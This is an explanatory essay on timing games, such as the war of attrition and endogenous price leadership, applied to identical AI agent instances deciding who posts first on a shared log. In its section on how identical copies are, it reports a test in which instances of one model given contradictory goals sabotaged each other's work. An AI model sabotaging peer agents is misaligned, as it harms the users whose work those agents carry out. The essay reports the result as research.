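# Who moves first when copies of an AI model can wait to see each other's move

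## Two copies, each able to wait for the other

A timing game is a game in which the players choose when to act as well as what to do. Economists have studied such games since at least 1934, when Heinrich von Stackelberg pointed out that rival firms care who moves first. The players are usually firms or animals, but they can now also be language models, which companies run as agents. An agent is a program that works through a task in many steps and can exchange messages with other programs. Often several agents run the same model, and each running session is called an instance, or copy. Two instances share weights (the numbers set by training) but may differ in prompt, name, history or random draws.

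Suppose two instances are each building half of a program, and each has to choose a format for exchanging data between the halves. They share a message log, where each can post its decision now or check again later to see what the other posted. The instance that posts second can build around the first choice instead of having to guess. Each would therefore rather wait, and an instance that opens an empty log learns only that the other hasn't posted yet either.

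Researchers already run experiments very close to this. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave five instances of one model private workspaces and a shared message board, with separate tools for posting and reading. Each instance worked at its own pace, with no turn order. The task was to learn hidden mathematical functions from a small number of test queries, in some runs only eight per function, so each one mattered. In one run with Google's Argon 4, an instance posted a message asking the others to hold their queries. They waited for the first results, then chose queries that complemented them. Waiting helped in that run because one instance volunteered to go first. In most runs with Anthropic's Fable 5.1, however, the instances checked an empty board, solved the problem alone and posted a summary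 at the end.

Some designers build waiting into their systems. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a board where an agent registers what it is waiting for, and the board wakes the agent when that happens. Under the instructions in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), an agent may wait only for a specific, required input from a peer that is still starting or running, and only when it has no useful independent work left. The rule is sensible, but two instances could both follow it and still wait on each other if each treats the other's decision as the required input.

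### What each copy stands to gain or lose

*Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (Steg, 2015) uses the following notation. A player who moves first and alone gets the leader payoff, L, and the other player, having seen that move, gets the follower payoff, F. If both move at the same moment, each gets the simultaneous payoff, M. A separate payoff applies if nobody ever moves. When F is greater than L, the game has a second-mover advantage, meaning that each player would rather the other went first.

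Waiting usually reduces the value of the outcome too. The discount factor, δ, is the share of that value that remains after each round of waiting.

From here on, the example uses F = 5, L = 3, M = 2 and a discount factor of δ = 0.9 per round. If neither copy ever moves, both get 0. Discounting depends only on the round of the first move, so a post in round 1 gives its author 3 and the reader 5, even though the reader acts later. If the first post comes in round 2, they get 2.7 and 4.5.

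| What happens | Payoffs to the two copies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One posts in round 1, the other reads | 3 and 5 | 8 |
| Both post in round 1 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Both wait five rounds, then one posts | 1.77 and 2.95 | 4.72 |
| Neither ever posts | 0 and 0 | 0 |

In the good outcome, one copy posts its move at once and the other reads it before moving. This can fail in three ways. In a deadlock, each copy waits for the other and neither ever moves. In simultaneous play, both stop waiting at the same moment, so neither can adapt to the other. In a delay, one copy eventually moves first, but only after the prize has shrunk.

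The benefit of holding out disappears fairly quickly. A copy that waits five rounds and gets its way ends up with 2.95, slightly less than the 3 it could have had by posting at the start. After seven rounds of waiting, the pair's total falls to 3.83, less than if they had collided in round 1. Deadlock is worse than either, and it may also be harder to spot, since a copy in a deadlock sees the same empty log as a copy that is about to get its way.

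### Why go second, and when to go first

The simplest reason to want to move second is that the second player can fit its choice to the first player's. In *Endogenous Price Leadership*, van Damme and Hurkens (2004) analyze two firms that sell similar products and compete on price. A firm that announces its price first sets it higher than it would if neither could see the other's price, because it knows its rival will also raise its price, but by less. Both firms earn more than they would if neither could see the other's price, and the second firm, which charges the lower price, earns more than the first.

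Their formulas can be applied to two firms with no production costs, and products so alike that each firm gains 0.9 of a unit in sales for every unit its rival adds to its price. The follower earns about 1.10, the leader 0.88, and each firm 0.83 if they choose at the same time. This is the same order as in the running example, F above L above M. The temptation can also be lopsided, since leading earns only 0.06 more than simultaneous play, while following earns 0.27 more.

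A copy may also wait because it fears exploitation, since the other can see a first move and take advantage of it. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so whoever shows a coin first loses. Here L is also below M, so going first is worse even than going together, unlike in the running example. The prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, has a milder version of the problem. There, an option to wait can look like protection against cooperating alone.

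Or moving first may be a burden that each player would rather leave to the other. Steg's example is a market that may not be able to support two firms for long. Each firm wants its rival to leave so that it can collect the monopoly profit, and puts up with poor returns in the hope that the rival will. For instances of a model, the burden is often having to use resources to find something out. In the experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues, an instance had to use part of its own budget to learn a new value of a function, but could read a value posted by a peer without penalty.

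Moving first is better when an early move forces the other player to make room. If the two firms compete on quantity instead of price, the one that commits first to a large output leaves its rival little choice but to produce less. Van Damme and Hurkens write that a firm typically does best as the leader, worst as the follower, and in between when both move at once. Two instances trying to book the last free slot on a shared machine for different users also benefit from moving first, so the danger is that both will rush. Economists call this preemption. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) contrasts it with the war of attrition, in which waiting reduces both players' payoffs and the one who waits longer takes the prize.

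Their own model illustrates how real cases can mix the two. Two shops hold old stock after replacement costs have gone up. Each earns a margin while it keeps the old price, and earns more once the other shop raises its price and customers come over. But those customers also use up its stock faster, so the last shop to raise its price risks running out.

*Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that in a broad class of two-firm games, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned from simultaneous play. The result holds when the game treats both firms alike, has a single symmetric equilibrium and meets one condition on how payoffs respond to the rival's choice. It rules out a middle case in which a player might settle for following because the follower earns less than the leader but still more than under simultaneous play. Identical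 players in these games therefore both want the same role.

### A quarrel over roles, or just a need for two roles

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Without randomness, the running example has only two equilibrium outcomes, in which one copy posts at once and the other reads. It is not an equilibrium for both copies to wait forever, because either could post now and get 3 instead of 0. Nor is it an equilibrium for both to post in round 1, because either could wait and get 5 instead of 2.

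Deadlock can still happen even though it fails the test. In an equilibrium, each player's plan is a best response to what the other will actually do, but two copies can make the same mistake about each other. If each expects the other to post at any moment, both will wait.

The equilibria that do pass give one copy a payoff of 3 and the other 5, and nothing in the payoffs determines which copy gets which. Steg objects that in timing games generally, equilibria without randomness typically give players unequal payoffs according to their roles, so someone has to assign the roles before the game starts. The conflict then becomes one over who gets which role.

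The other route is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. A strategy is symmetric when all the players follow it, and it is a symmetric equilibrium if no single player gains by departing from it. In the running example, a symmetric equilibrium has to be mixed. Hamilton and Slutsky's two-period models and the war of attrition provide ways to work out its probabilities.

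All of this assumes that each copy cares about its own payoff. If both halves of the program instead belong to one user who cares only about the total, neither copy has a reason to hold out for the 5, because the total is 8 whichever posts first. Their interests no longer conflict, but one copy still needs to post and the other to read.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) give an example of this second problem in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. One group of people needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work, and two identical self-driving taxis must each pick a destination. The team scores 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they go to the same place, regardless of which taxi makes which trip. If both have to follow the same rule, the best rule is for each to toss a fair coin, which scores 1.5 on average. The team loses the other half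 point only because nothing distinguishes one taxi from the other.

Sometimes splitting up is not worth attempting. In another of their examples, ten robots score 1 if they all take action *a*, and very slightly more than 1 if exactly one takes *b* while the other nine take *c*. Anything else scores nothing. If the robots all follow the same random rule, they will get the one-and-nine split at most 39% of the time, so they should all take *a*.

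Which problem a pair of instances faces depends on their instructions, even when they share weights. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic tested this by having three instances of the same model each translate the same piece of software into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the instances soon assumed that their peers were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. The goals were deliberately contradictory, so the result doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. But it does show that copies of one model don't always treat each other's goals as their own.

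### How identical is identical?

"The same model" can mean several things, and the chance of a good outcome depends heavily on which.

In the strictest case, two instances have the same weights, prompt, history and random draws, and the computer does the same arithmetic for both, so they produce exactly the same text. If they also start together, they can deadlock or post simultaneously, but they can never reach the outcome that gives one of them 3 and the other 5, because that requires them to act differently.

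At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the server draws one at random. Two instances with the same probabilities but separate draws follow the same mixed strategy but can still act differently. If each posts in round 1 with probability one half, then half the time exactly one of them posts, which is the useful outcome. A quarter of the time both post, and a quarter of the time both wait. If the two instances get the same draws, they always either both post or both wait.

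An operator can switch off the draws by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the server take the most likely token every time. Even then, two instances often aren't exact duplicates. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to servers processing many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order can change the result because computers round at each step. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The text one user gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is with other users' requests.

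In a small test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt run at temperature zero gave a different output in a batch of eight identical prompts than it gave alone, with the first difference at token 58. Larger batches matched the original output, so the test shows that batching can change the output but gives little evidence of how often. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the texts can diverge further after the first difference because every later token depends on the ones before it. Fixing the random seed does not prevent these differences, since the seed controls only the sampling.

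These accidents are unreliable. A different word at token 58 may not lead to a different decision, and copies with separate random draws still behave much alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one model at the same time to build a game together, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies that had separate seeds and could not communicate. It found that their similarity helps in games where they have to match, but in games where they have to differ, several of the smaller models scored close to the worst possible result.

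In the loosest sense, copies are two instances that share weights and little else. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) say an exact copy would need the same base model, the same quantization (the numerical precision at which the server stores the weights), the same surrounding software and the same prompt. They think an agent will rarely meet an exact copy in practice, so they treat similarity as a matter of degree, from 0 to 100%.

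Ordinary deployments tend to give copies a way to avoid waiting for each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains how to run several instances of the company's coding agent at once, with one session as the team lead and the others as teammates. Each session has its own mailbox, and a file lock prevents two of them from claiming the same task at the same time. The teammates run on the lead's model unless someone chooses another, but the lead can assign each task to a named teammate, so none of them has to wait to see who will take it.

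## Two-period models of who moves first

The simplest way to study the choice between acting and waiting is to allow only two periods for acting. Hamilton and Slutsky (1988) built two such models in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1990, and economists have used both models ever since. In each, a player who doesn't move in period 1 has to move in period 2, so deadlock is impossible. At worst, both players wait and then move at the same time in period 2.

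### Announcing a period, then moving in that order

In the observable delay game, each player announces a period without knowing the other's choice. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, describe these announcements as binding. Each player then learns the other's announcement, and both act in the periods they announced. As Lambertini (1998) explains in *Time Consistency in Games of Timing*, the announcements take no real time, so waiting does not itself lower payoffs. Two players who both choose period 2 get the same payoffs as two who both choose period 1.

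The whole game fits in a small table, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B moves early | B moves late |
|---|---|---|
| A moves early | M, M | L, F |
| A moves late | F, L | M, M |

The outcome depends on the order of the three payoffs. Suppose L > M > F, so that leading is best and following is worst. Moving early is then better whatever the other player does, because it gives M instead of F against an early rival and L instead of M against a late one. Both players therefore move early, and each gets M.

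In the running example, F = 5, L = 3 and M = 2, so F > L > M. A copy does better by waiting if the other posts early, and by posting early if the other waits. In each of the two equilibria without randomness, then, one copy again posts early and the other waits. Lambertini shows that, in general, moving in sequence can be an equilibrium only if the leader and the follower both do at least as well as they would by moving at the same time.

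There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each copy goes early with the same probability p. A copy that goes early gets M if the other does too, and L otherwise. A copy that waits gets F if the other goes early, and M otherwise. Neither copy will randomize unless the two options pay the same on average:

pM + (1 − p)L = pF + (1 − p)M

Solving for p gives

p = (L − M) / ((L − M) + (F − M))

Here L − M is 1 and F − M is 3, so each copy goes early with probability 1/4. Both wait until the last period 9 times in 16, both go early once in 16, and one leads the other the remaining 6 times. Each copy's average payoff is 2.75.

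That is less than the leader's payoff of 3, so each copy would do better if it were assigned the worse role, leader. This holds for any numbers with F > L > M, because a copy that goes early gets L at best and sometimes gets M.

A bigger prize for following makes the copies less likely to move in sequence. If F rises from 5 to 11, a pair that does move in sequence earns a total of 14 instead of 8. But each copy then goes early only 10% of the time, so both wait 81% of the time. Each copy's average payoff rises only from 2.75 to 2.9, so the copies miss almost all of the potential gain.

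Adding more rounds doesn't help much either, as long as waiting is free. If nobody posts in the first of three rounds, the copies face the two-round game, which is worth 2.75 to each. Posting alone in round 1 is now only 0.25 better than both waiting, so p falls to 1/13, and both copies wait in round 1 85% of the time. Similarly, Van Damme and Hurkens find that when price-setting firms with different costs can fix their prices at many dates before a market opens, both wait until just before the opening.

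Two copies without labels can't play either of the sequential equilibria, although both equilibria are better for the pair. A copy can't follow "A posts and B waits" if it doesn't know whether it is A. To play a sequential equilibrium, the copies need a fact that differs between them and that both know how to use.

In a third case, L is below M and F is above it, so waiting is better whatever the other player does. Normally L can't fall below M, since a leader could always choose the action it would have chosen in simultaneous play. Lambertini describes an exception in which two firms decide when to announce their prices before they decide the quality of their products, so the order of pricing affects the qualities too. If better quality makes each unit more expensive to produce, the price leader earns less than it would under simultaneous pricing, so both firms put off pricing until the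 last moment.

Lambertini adds that the firms will stick to the plan only if something forces them to, because once they have fixed their qualities, they would rather set prices one after the other. An instance that posts "I'll decide first" on a message board has the same problem, since nothing makes it follow through.

### Where the three payoffs come from

Price competition puts the three payoffs in the same order as the running example. The payoffs follow from simple algebra. Two firms have no costs, and each sells 1 − p + p′/2 units, where p is now its own price and p′ is its rival's. A firm earns p(1 − p + p′/2), so its best reply to p′ is 1/2 + p′/4.

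If the firms set their prices at the same time, each price must be the best reply to the other. Both prices are then 2/3, and each firm earns 4/9, or about 0.444.

A leader that charges p knows its rival will reply with a price of 1/2 + p/4. Putting that reply into the leader's profit gives p(5/4 − 7p/8), which is highest at p = 5/7. The leader then earns 25/56, or about 0.446. The follower charges 19/28, slightly less than the leader, and earns about 0.460.

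So F > L > M, but the differences are small. Compared with moving together, leading earns 0.002 more and following earns 0.016 more. In the symmetric equilibrium of the observable delay game, each firm therefore moves early only 11% of the time, and both wait 79% of the time. Moving in sequence would raise the firms' combined profit by only about 2%, whereas a pair of copies with the running example's payoffs loses half its total when both move at once.

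Quantity competition reverses the order. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) analyzes two firms that choose how much to produce, where the market price falls as total output rises. If the firms have equal costs and the price exceeds unit cost by 1 minus total output, a leader produces 1/2 and earns 1/8, and the follower produces 1/4 and earns 1/16. Firms that choose together produce 1/3 each and earn 1/9 each. This is the L > M > F case, so both announce period 1. Rushing doesn't hurt the firms here, because their combined profit is higher when they move together than when one leads.

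Both firms want the same role in each example because both games meet the conditions of von Stengel's theorem, under which F is either above L or below M. The theorem requires a symmetric game with a unique symmetric equilibrium. It also requires that when a player always makes its best reply, its payoff moves in one direction as the rival's choice increases.

These conditions are enough if best replies change continuously. To see why, let b(y) be what a player earns from its best reply to the other player's choice y, and let n be the choice both make in simultaneous play, so that b(n) = M. Suppose b rises with y, as it does when the players set prices.

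If the leader chooses some x above n, the follower earns b(x). The follower's reply must be lower than x, because n is the only choice that is a best reply to itself. Even a best reply to that lower choice would earn the leader less than b(x), so F is greater than L. If the leader chooses x below n, the follower earns b(x), which is less than b(n), so F is less than M. When b falls as y rises, as it does with quantities, F is greater than L if x is below n and less than M if x is above n.

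*Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (2010) extends Hamilton and Slutsky's model to games such as contests, where a player's best reply can rise over some range of the other player's choices and fall over another. In these games too, whether players prefer to lead or follow depends on how each one's choice affects the other's payoff.

Players who differ from each other can sometimes avoid the conflict. Lambertini reports Hamilton and Slutsky's result for a case where one firm sets a price and the other a quantity, so that one firm's best reply rises with its rival's choice and the other's falls. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which a particular firm goes second. A counterexample Rabah Amir published in 1995 showed that the result also requires each firm's payoff to move in only one direction as its rival's choice increases. Neither version applies to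 two copies with the same task and payoffs.

### Committing without knowing when the other will move

A shared message log is closer to Hamilton and Slutsky's other model, the action commitment game, which has no announcements. In period 1 each player either commits to an action, such as a price, or waits. A player who waits sees what the other did in period 1 before choosing in period 2. A player who commits in period 1 doesn't know whether the other is committing too.

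In the observable delay game, two firms that both pick period 1 learn this before they choose quantities, so they can play the simultaneous quantities. In the action commitment game, both might produce the leader's quantity, each hoping that the other is waiting. In the example above, total output would then be 1 and neither firm would make any profit. Price-setting firms don't face this risk. If both commit to the leader's price of 5/7, each earns 0.459, almost as much as a follower, although either could earn slightly more by undercutting the other.

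When waiting is free, the game has three equilibria in which neither firm randomizes. In two of them, one firm commits to its leader action while the other waits. In the third, each firm commits in period 1 to the action it would choose if they had to move simultaneously.

Hamilton and Slutsky regarded the third as less plausible. Committing to the simultaneous price of 2/3 is never better for a firm than waiting, and is sometimes worse. If its rival waits, the rival will reply with 2/3, and the firm earns what it would have earned by waiting. If its rival commits to some other price, the firm would have done better to wait and reply to it.

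The price-setting version also has no equilibrium in which both firms randomize, even when waiting is free, as van Damme and Hurkens prove in their 2001 working paper. The 11% figure therefore applies only to the observable delay game. The 1/4 in the running example still holds, because a copy there can only post or wait, and the table fixes the payoffs.

### Letting risk choose the leader

If either player could lead, perhaps some difference between them makes one order more natural. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test called risk dominance, under which players who don't know which of two equilibria to expect settle on the one that is less risky to play. When each player has two options, the test is to calculate how much each would lose by departing alone from a given equilibrium, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

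Van Damme and Hurkens studied price-setting firms with different costs, using the full version of the test, which applies to games with more options. Both firms want to follow, but the high-cost firm gains slightly more from it. With the demand used above and unit costs of 0.75 and 0.25, the high-cost firm gains 0.0077 by following instead of leading, and the low-cost firm gains 0.0063.

The test traces how the firms' beliefs change as they think the game through. At first, each expects the other to commit to a price but isn't sure which one, so both plan to wait. As each comes to think it more likely that the other also plans to wait, committing becomes more attractive. The low-cost firm switches to committing first, so it leads.

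The test's choice of leader depends on the options the firms have. Van Damme and Hurkens measure progress from the initial beliefs to the final ones on a scale from 0 to 1. If a firm can only wait or commit to its leader price, the high-cost firm gives in first, at 0.41, and the low-cost firm would have held out until 0.48. If a firm can also commit early to its follower price, which is safer, the low-cost firm gives in at 0.01 and the high-cost firm at 0.12. Leaving out this sensible option therefore makes the test choose the wrong leader.

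When firms choose quantities, the two methods agree, and the low-cost firm again leads. It gains more by committing than its rival would, and loses less if both commit. *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* (Amir and Stepanova, 2006) also finds that the low-cost firm leads when firms choose prices and demand is linear. For more general demand, it shows that a firm with a large enough cost advantage would rather lead than follow. In the experiment in *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019), people playing low-cost firms set prices early more often than those playing high-cost firms, but the most common outcome was for both to wait.

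The test can't choose a leader when the players are identical. In the running example, a leader who waits instead loses 1 and a follower who posts instead loses 3, so the product of the losses is 3 whichever copy leads. Swapping the copies' names turns one equilibrium into the other without changing any payoff, so no method based only on payoffs can choose between them. Van Damme and Hurkens conclude that when costs are equal, both firms must commit to the simultaneous price in the solution, but their usual way of tracing beliefs doesn't work in that case and they don't give a direct proof.

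Any difference in cost, however small, breaks the tie. Two instances with different amounts of budget left could break a tie the same way, but only if each knew both amounts and both drew the same conclusion from them.

### Why a small cost of waiting removes the leader

In the models so far, waiting costs a firm nothing. *Cost of delay and endogenous price leadership* (Pastine and Pastine, 2004) adds a cost of delay to the price-setting action commitment game. Customers buy only once both firms have named a price, so a firm that waits until period 2 receives its profit later. The paper proves that any cost of delay, however small, leaves only one equilibrium, in which both firms commit to the simultaneous price in period 1.

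The proof begins with the sequential equilibria. Suppose one firm, the leader, is certain to name 5/7 in period 1. The follower can work out this price and its own best reply, 19/28, without seeing the leader move. Naming 19/28 in period 1 earns the follower the same profit sooner than waiting until period 2, so it doesn't wait. But then 5/7 is no longer the leader's best price, because the follower won't be reacting to it.

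The firms will not both wait either. If one expects the other to wait, it can commit to the leader price in period 1 and earn the leader's profit in period 2, which is higher than the profit from setting prices simultaneously in that period. But if both commit to a price of 2/3 in period 1, neither can gain by changing its price or by waiting.

The remaining possibility is that firms randomize their timing. A firm's profit curve has one peak, so it has a single best price to commit to and can randomize only between committing and waiting. The best price would be the leader price if the rival waits, and the best reply to the rival's price if the rival also commits. The firm has to choose without knowing which will happen, and Pastine and Pastine show that it chooses a price strictly between the simultaneous price and the leader price.

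Instead of waiting, a firm could in period 1 name its best reply to the rival's compromise price. If the rival commits, this earns at least as much as waiting, since the firm would have named the same price later. If the rival waits, the firm becomes the leader with a price between 2/3 and 5/7, and any price in that range earns a leader more than simultaneous play does. For example, if the rival's compromise price is 0.70, the best reply is 0.675, which earns 0.4451 if the rival waits, against 0.4444 if both wait. Committing is therefore better than waiting, so neither firm will randomize between them.

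A tiny cost of committing early has a very different effect. *Randomized Strategy Equilibrium and Simultaneous-Move Outcome in the Action Commitment Game* (Matsumura, Murooka and Ogawa, 2009) adds such a cost to a model of competing firms. If the cost is small enough, the equilibrium in which both firms commit early disappears, the two sequential equilibria survive, and a new one appears in which the firms randomize. As the cost shrinks toward zero, the firms in this randomized equilibrium commit early more often, until their behavior is almost the same as in simultaneous play.

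However, the probability of going early rises slowly as the cost of leading shrinks. Under the paper's formula for quantity competition, each firm goes early only about half the time when that cost is 1% of the profit from moving simultaneously, and about 80% of the time when it is 0.1%. To predict what two agents will do, a designer therefore needs to know whether posting first or waiting reduces their payoffs more, even if both reductions look negligible.

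Pastine and Pastine's result doesn't apply directly to the running example. Their follower can respond to a price it hasn't seen because it can calculate what the price will be, but an instance that has to build around a data format can't do so until it knows the format. It gets 2 if it posts in round 1 without knowing the format, and 5 if it waits and reads the format first. Even if waiting reduced its payoff by a tenth, it would still get 4.5, so it would wait.

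With two rounds and the example's discount factor of 0.9, both sequential equilibria and the random one still exist. Two copies that both wait get 1.8 each instead of 2, which raises the chance that each posts early in the random equilibrium from 1/4 to 2/7. Both still wait 51% of the time, compared with 56% without discounting.

Copies of one model may sometimes resemble Pastine and Pastine's firms more than this suggests. An instance that would pick the data format JSON has some reason to think its twin would too. If it's confident enough, it can build for JSON straight away, and it gains much less from reading the log.

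The two-period limit also matters, because a firm that passes up period 1 has to wait a whole period and then can't hold out any longer. When Pastine and Pastine let the firms act at any moment, with no deadline, there is again an equilibrium in which the firms wait for a random time, so one firm may lead and the other follow.

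## Open-ended waiting and the war of attrition

In the two-period models, a player who waits has to move in the next period. Copies that share a message log usually have no such deadline. A copy that finds the log empty can keep checking it for as long as waiting seems worthwhile. If each copy waits for the other to post first, they are in a war of attrition.

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced this game in 1974 to study conflicts between animals over a prize. No fixed staying time can last in a population, because if every animal leaves after ten minutes, one that stays for eleven wins every contest. The strategy that lasts is to choose a staying time at random. Bishop and Cannings studied a more general version in 1978, but they looked only for symmetric equilibria that pass a test of evolutionary stability. To pass, a strategy must be a best reply to itself, and against any other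 best reply it must do better than that reply does against itself.

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, dropped these restrictions and worked out every Nash equilibrium of the two-player game, including those in which the players have different payoffs or behave differently. Their model mainly assumes that moving second is better than moving first, that it is better than moving at the same time, and that the payoff from moving first falls over time. The running example meets all three conditions.

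### The rate at which each copy gives way

Suppose the two copies can post at any moment instead of once per round. A payoff then loses value continuously at a discount rate r, keeping a share e^(−rt) of its value after time t. A discount factor of 0.9 per round corresponds to r ≈ 0.105.

Both copies follow the same random rule, in which a copy that has waited so far posts with probability h per unit of time, called the hazard rate. A copy can post now and get L, or wait a short time dt and then post. During that wait, the other copy posts with probability h·dt, which gives the waiting copy F instead of L. The expected gain from waiting is h(F − L)dt, but L shrinks by rL·dt in the meantime.

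If the gain were larger than the cost, both copies would keep waiting and neither would post at rate h. If the cost were larger, both would post at once, and then each would do better to hold back. In a symmetric equilibrium the two must therefore be equal:

h(F − L) = rL, so h = rL / (F − L)

With F = 5 and L = 3, each copy posts at a rate of 1.5r, or about 0.16 per round. The simultaneous payoff M doesn't affect this rate, because two independent random times almost never coincide.

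A constant hazard rate h means that waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that a copy is still waiting after time t is e^(−ht). A copy that has already waited ten rounds is no closer to giving in than one that has just started, because it can't recover the time it has lost, and what it would lose by waiting longer has shrunk in the same proportion as the prize. The first post from either copy arrives at rate 3r, so the average wait is 1/(3r), or about 3.2 rounds.

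Each copy's expected payoff is exactly L, which is 3 here. Each copy is willing to post at the very start, which would give it 3, and it wouldn't be if waiting were worth more. If the copies could settle their roles at once by tossing a coin, each would expect 4. Without the coin, the losses from waiting cancel the whole benefit of sometimes coming second.

Patience doesn't help. If the copies discount half as fast, they wait twice as long and still expect 3 each. A bigger prize for the follower doesn't help either, but a bigger payoff for the leader does:

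| F | L | Average wait in rounds | Expected total for the pair | Total if one posts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3.2 | 6 | 8 |
| 11 | 3 | 12.7 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.2 | 8 | 9 |
| 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 7 | 8 |

In the last row, the follower gives half a point to the leader. The transfer itself adds nothing to their combined payoff, but the pair gains a full point because it spends less time waiting. A designer who wants two agents to stop stalling should therefore reduce the disadvantage of going first rather than make going second even easier, which prolongs the wait.

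### The same contest in rounds

A contest played in rounds more closely models agents that check a log at intervals. Let p be the probability that a copy posts in any round when the log is still empty, and let V be the contest's value to each copy at the start of such a round.

As in the two-round game, posting is worth 2p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − p. A copy that waits gets F if the other posts. Otherwise it faces the same contest one round later, worth 0.9V. Both options must be worth V, so

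3 − p = 5p + 0.9(1 − p)(3 − p)

This simplifies to 0.9p² + 2.4p − 0.3 = 0, which gives p ≈ 0.12 and V ≈ 2.88.

In each round, both copies wait 78% of the time. They are still waiting after five rounds 28% of the time and after ten rounds 8% of the time. When the contest ends, only one copy has posted in about 94% of cases.

In the two-round game with the same discounting, the copies moved simultaneously 59% of the time. Without a deadline they rarely do, but they lose time waiting. Each copy still does slightly better than in the two-round game, which was worth only 2.71 to each. A distant deadline makes almost no difference. With five rounds, each copy posts in the first round with a probability of 12.2%, close to the figure for a game with no deadline.

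Checking the log more often prevents almost all collisions but doesn't remove the delay. If the copies check ten times as often, with the same discounting over time, fewer than 1% of contests end in a collision and each copy's expected payoff is 2.98. The average wait is still a little over three of the original rounds.

All of this depends on the two copies drawing their random numbers separately. If they shared draws, each would get only 1.15 from the same 12% rule. Even with separate draws, copies that expect to choose alike can do better by posting sooner than they would in equilibrium.

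### More copies, longer waits

Suppose there are N copies and only one has to act, for example by using part of its budget to run a test whose result all of them can read. The copy that acts gets L, and each of the others gets F. This is the same kind of problem that Bliss and Nalebuff analyzed in 1984, when they treated the private supply of a public good as a waiting contest.

A copy that waits now has N − 1 others that might act first. For waiting and acting to be equally good, their combined rate must equal the rate that a single rival had before. Each copy's rate is therefore

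h = rL / ((N − 1)(F − L))

With ten copies and the running payoffs, each copy acts at a rate of r/6, one ninth of the rate in a pair. Having more copies that could act doesn't fully make up for this, so the average wait rises from 3.2 rounds with two copies to 5.7 with ten. As N increases, the wait approaches 6.3 rounds, twice the wait for a pair.

Waiting also lowers the group's total payoff. If one of the ten copies acted immediately, it would get 3 and the other nine would get 5 each, for a total of 48. In the symmetric equilibrium, each copy expects 3 however many copies there are, so the ten together expect 30.

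### When one player gives way at once

The symmetric equilibrium is one of many. Hendricks and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium in which one player moves immediately or both wait until the end. In one such equilibrium of the running example, copy A posts at once because it expects B to hold out, and B holds out because it expects A to post. A prefers to post immediately as long as B would give way at a rate below 1.5r, so B doesn't need to hold out forever.

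There is a range of other equilibria between this one and the symmetric one. In each, A posts at the start with some probability q, and if it doesn't, both copies then post at the usual rate. A's expected payoff is 3 for every q, while B's is 3 + 2q. The symmetric equilibrium is the case q = 0, so it is the worst of the range for the pair. As in the two-period games, two copies can use the better equilibria only if they know which of them is A.

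A fallback at a deadline can produce a stand-off in equilibrium. Suppose the user will eventually step in and choose the data format, which leaves each copy with a payoff worth 1 at the start of the contest. Posting alone is worth 3 at first but falls to 1 by about 10.4 rounds. Until then, the copies post at the usual rate. After that, both prefer to wait for the user. One contest in 27 reaches this point without a post.

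If the deadline comes sooner, the continuous model has no random equilibrium. The usual rate always leaves some chance that both copies are still waiting at the deadline, and each would then rather have posted a moment earlier. Hendricks and colleagues point to a study by Wilson of oil companies that lose a lease if they haven't drilled by a certain date. In such cases, the only remaining equilibria are those in which one player gives way at once. The problem comes from treating time as continuous and disappears if the players move in rounds.

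A small difference between the players can also remove the random equilibrium when there is a fallback. Suppose the fallback is worth 1 to A and 1.1 to B. B stops being willing to post first after about 9.5 rounds, while A stays willing until 10.4. Between those times, B will never post, so A has no reason to wait and posts at once. Just before 9.5 rounds, B can see that A is about to post, so B waits, and A again gains nothing by waiting. The same argument carries back to the start, so A, the copy with the worse fallback, posts immediately.

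This argument works only if each player knows both fallbacks precisely and trusts the other to follow every step of the reasoning. For exact copies, the argument has no first step, because neither copy loses interest in posting before the other.

### Why the faster firm leads more often

Pastine and Pastine apply the war of attrition to firms that choose prices and can announce them at any time. Sales begin only after both have announced, and each firm needs a fixed time to react to the other's price. As in their two-period model, the cost of delay rules out any equilibrium in which a particular firm always leads. In one equilibrium, both firms immediately announce the prices they would choose if they moved simultaneously. Their Proposition 2 shows that there is also an equilibrium in which each firm waits for a random time, and this is the only kind in which one firm leads and the other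 follows.

If the firms have the same payoffs and discount rate, and A and B take times a and b to react, B announces at the rate

rL / (F·e^(r(b − a)) − L)

With equal reaction times, each player moves at the rate rL/(F − L), where r is the discount rate and L and F are the leader's and follower's payoffs. The price-setting firms in the previous section earned about 0.446 as leader and 0.460 as follower. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the average wait before one of them announces a price is just under four months.

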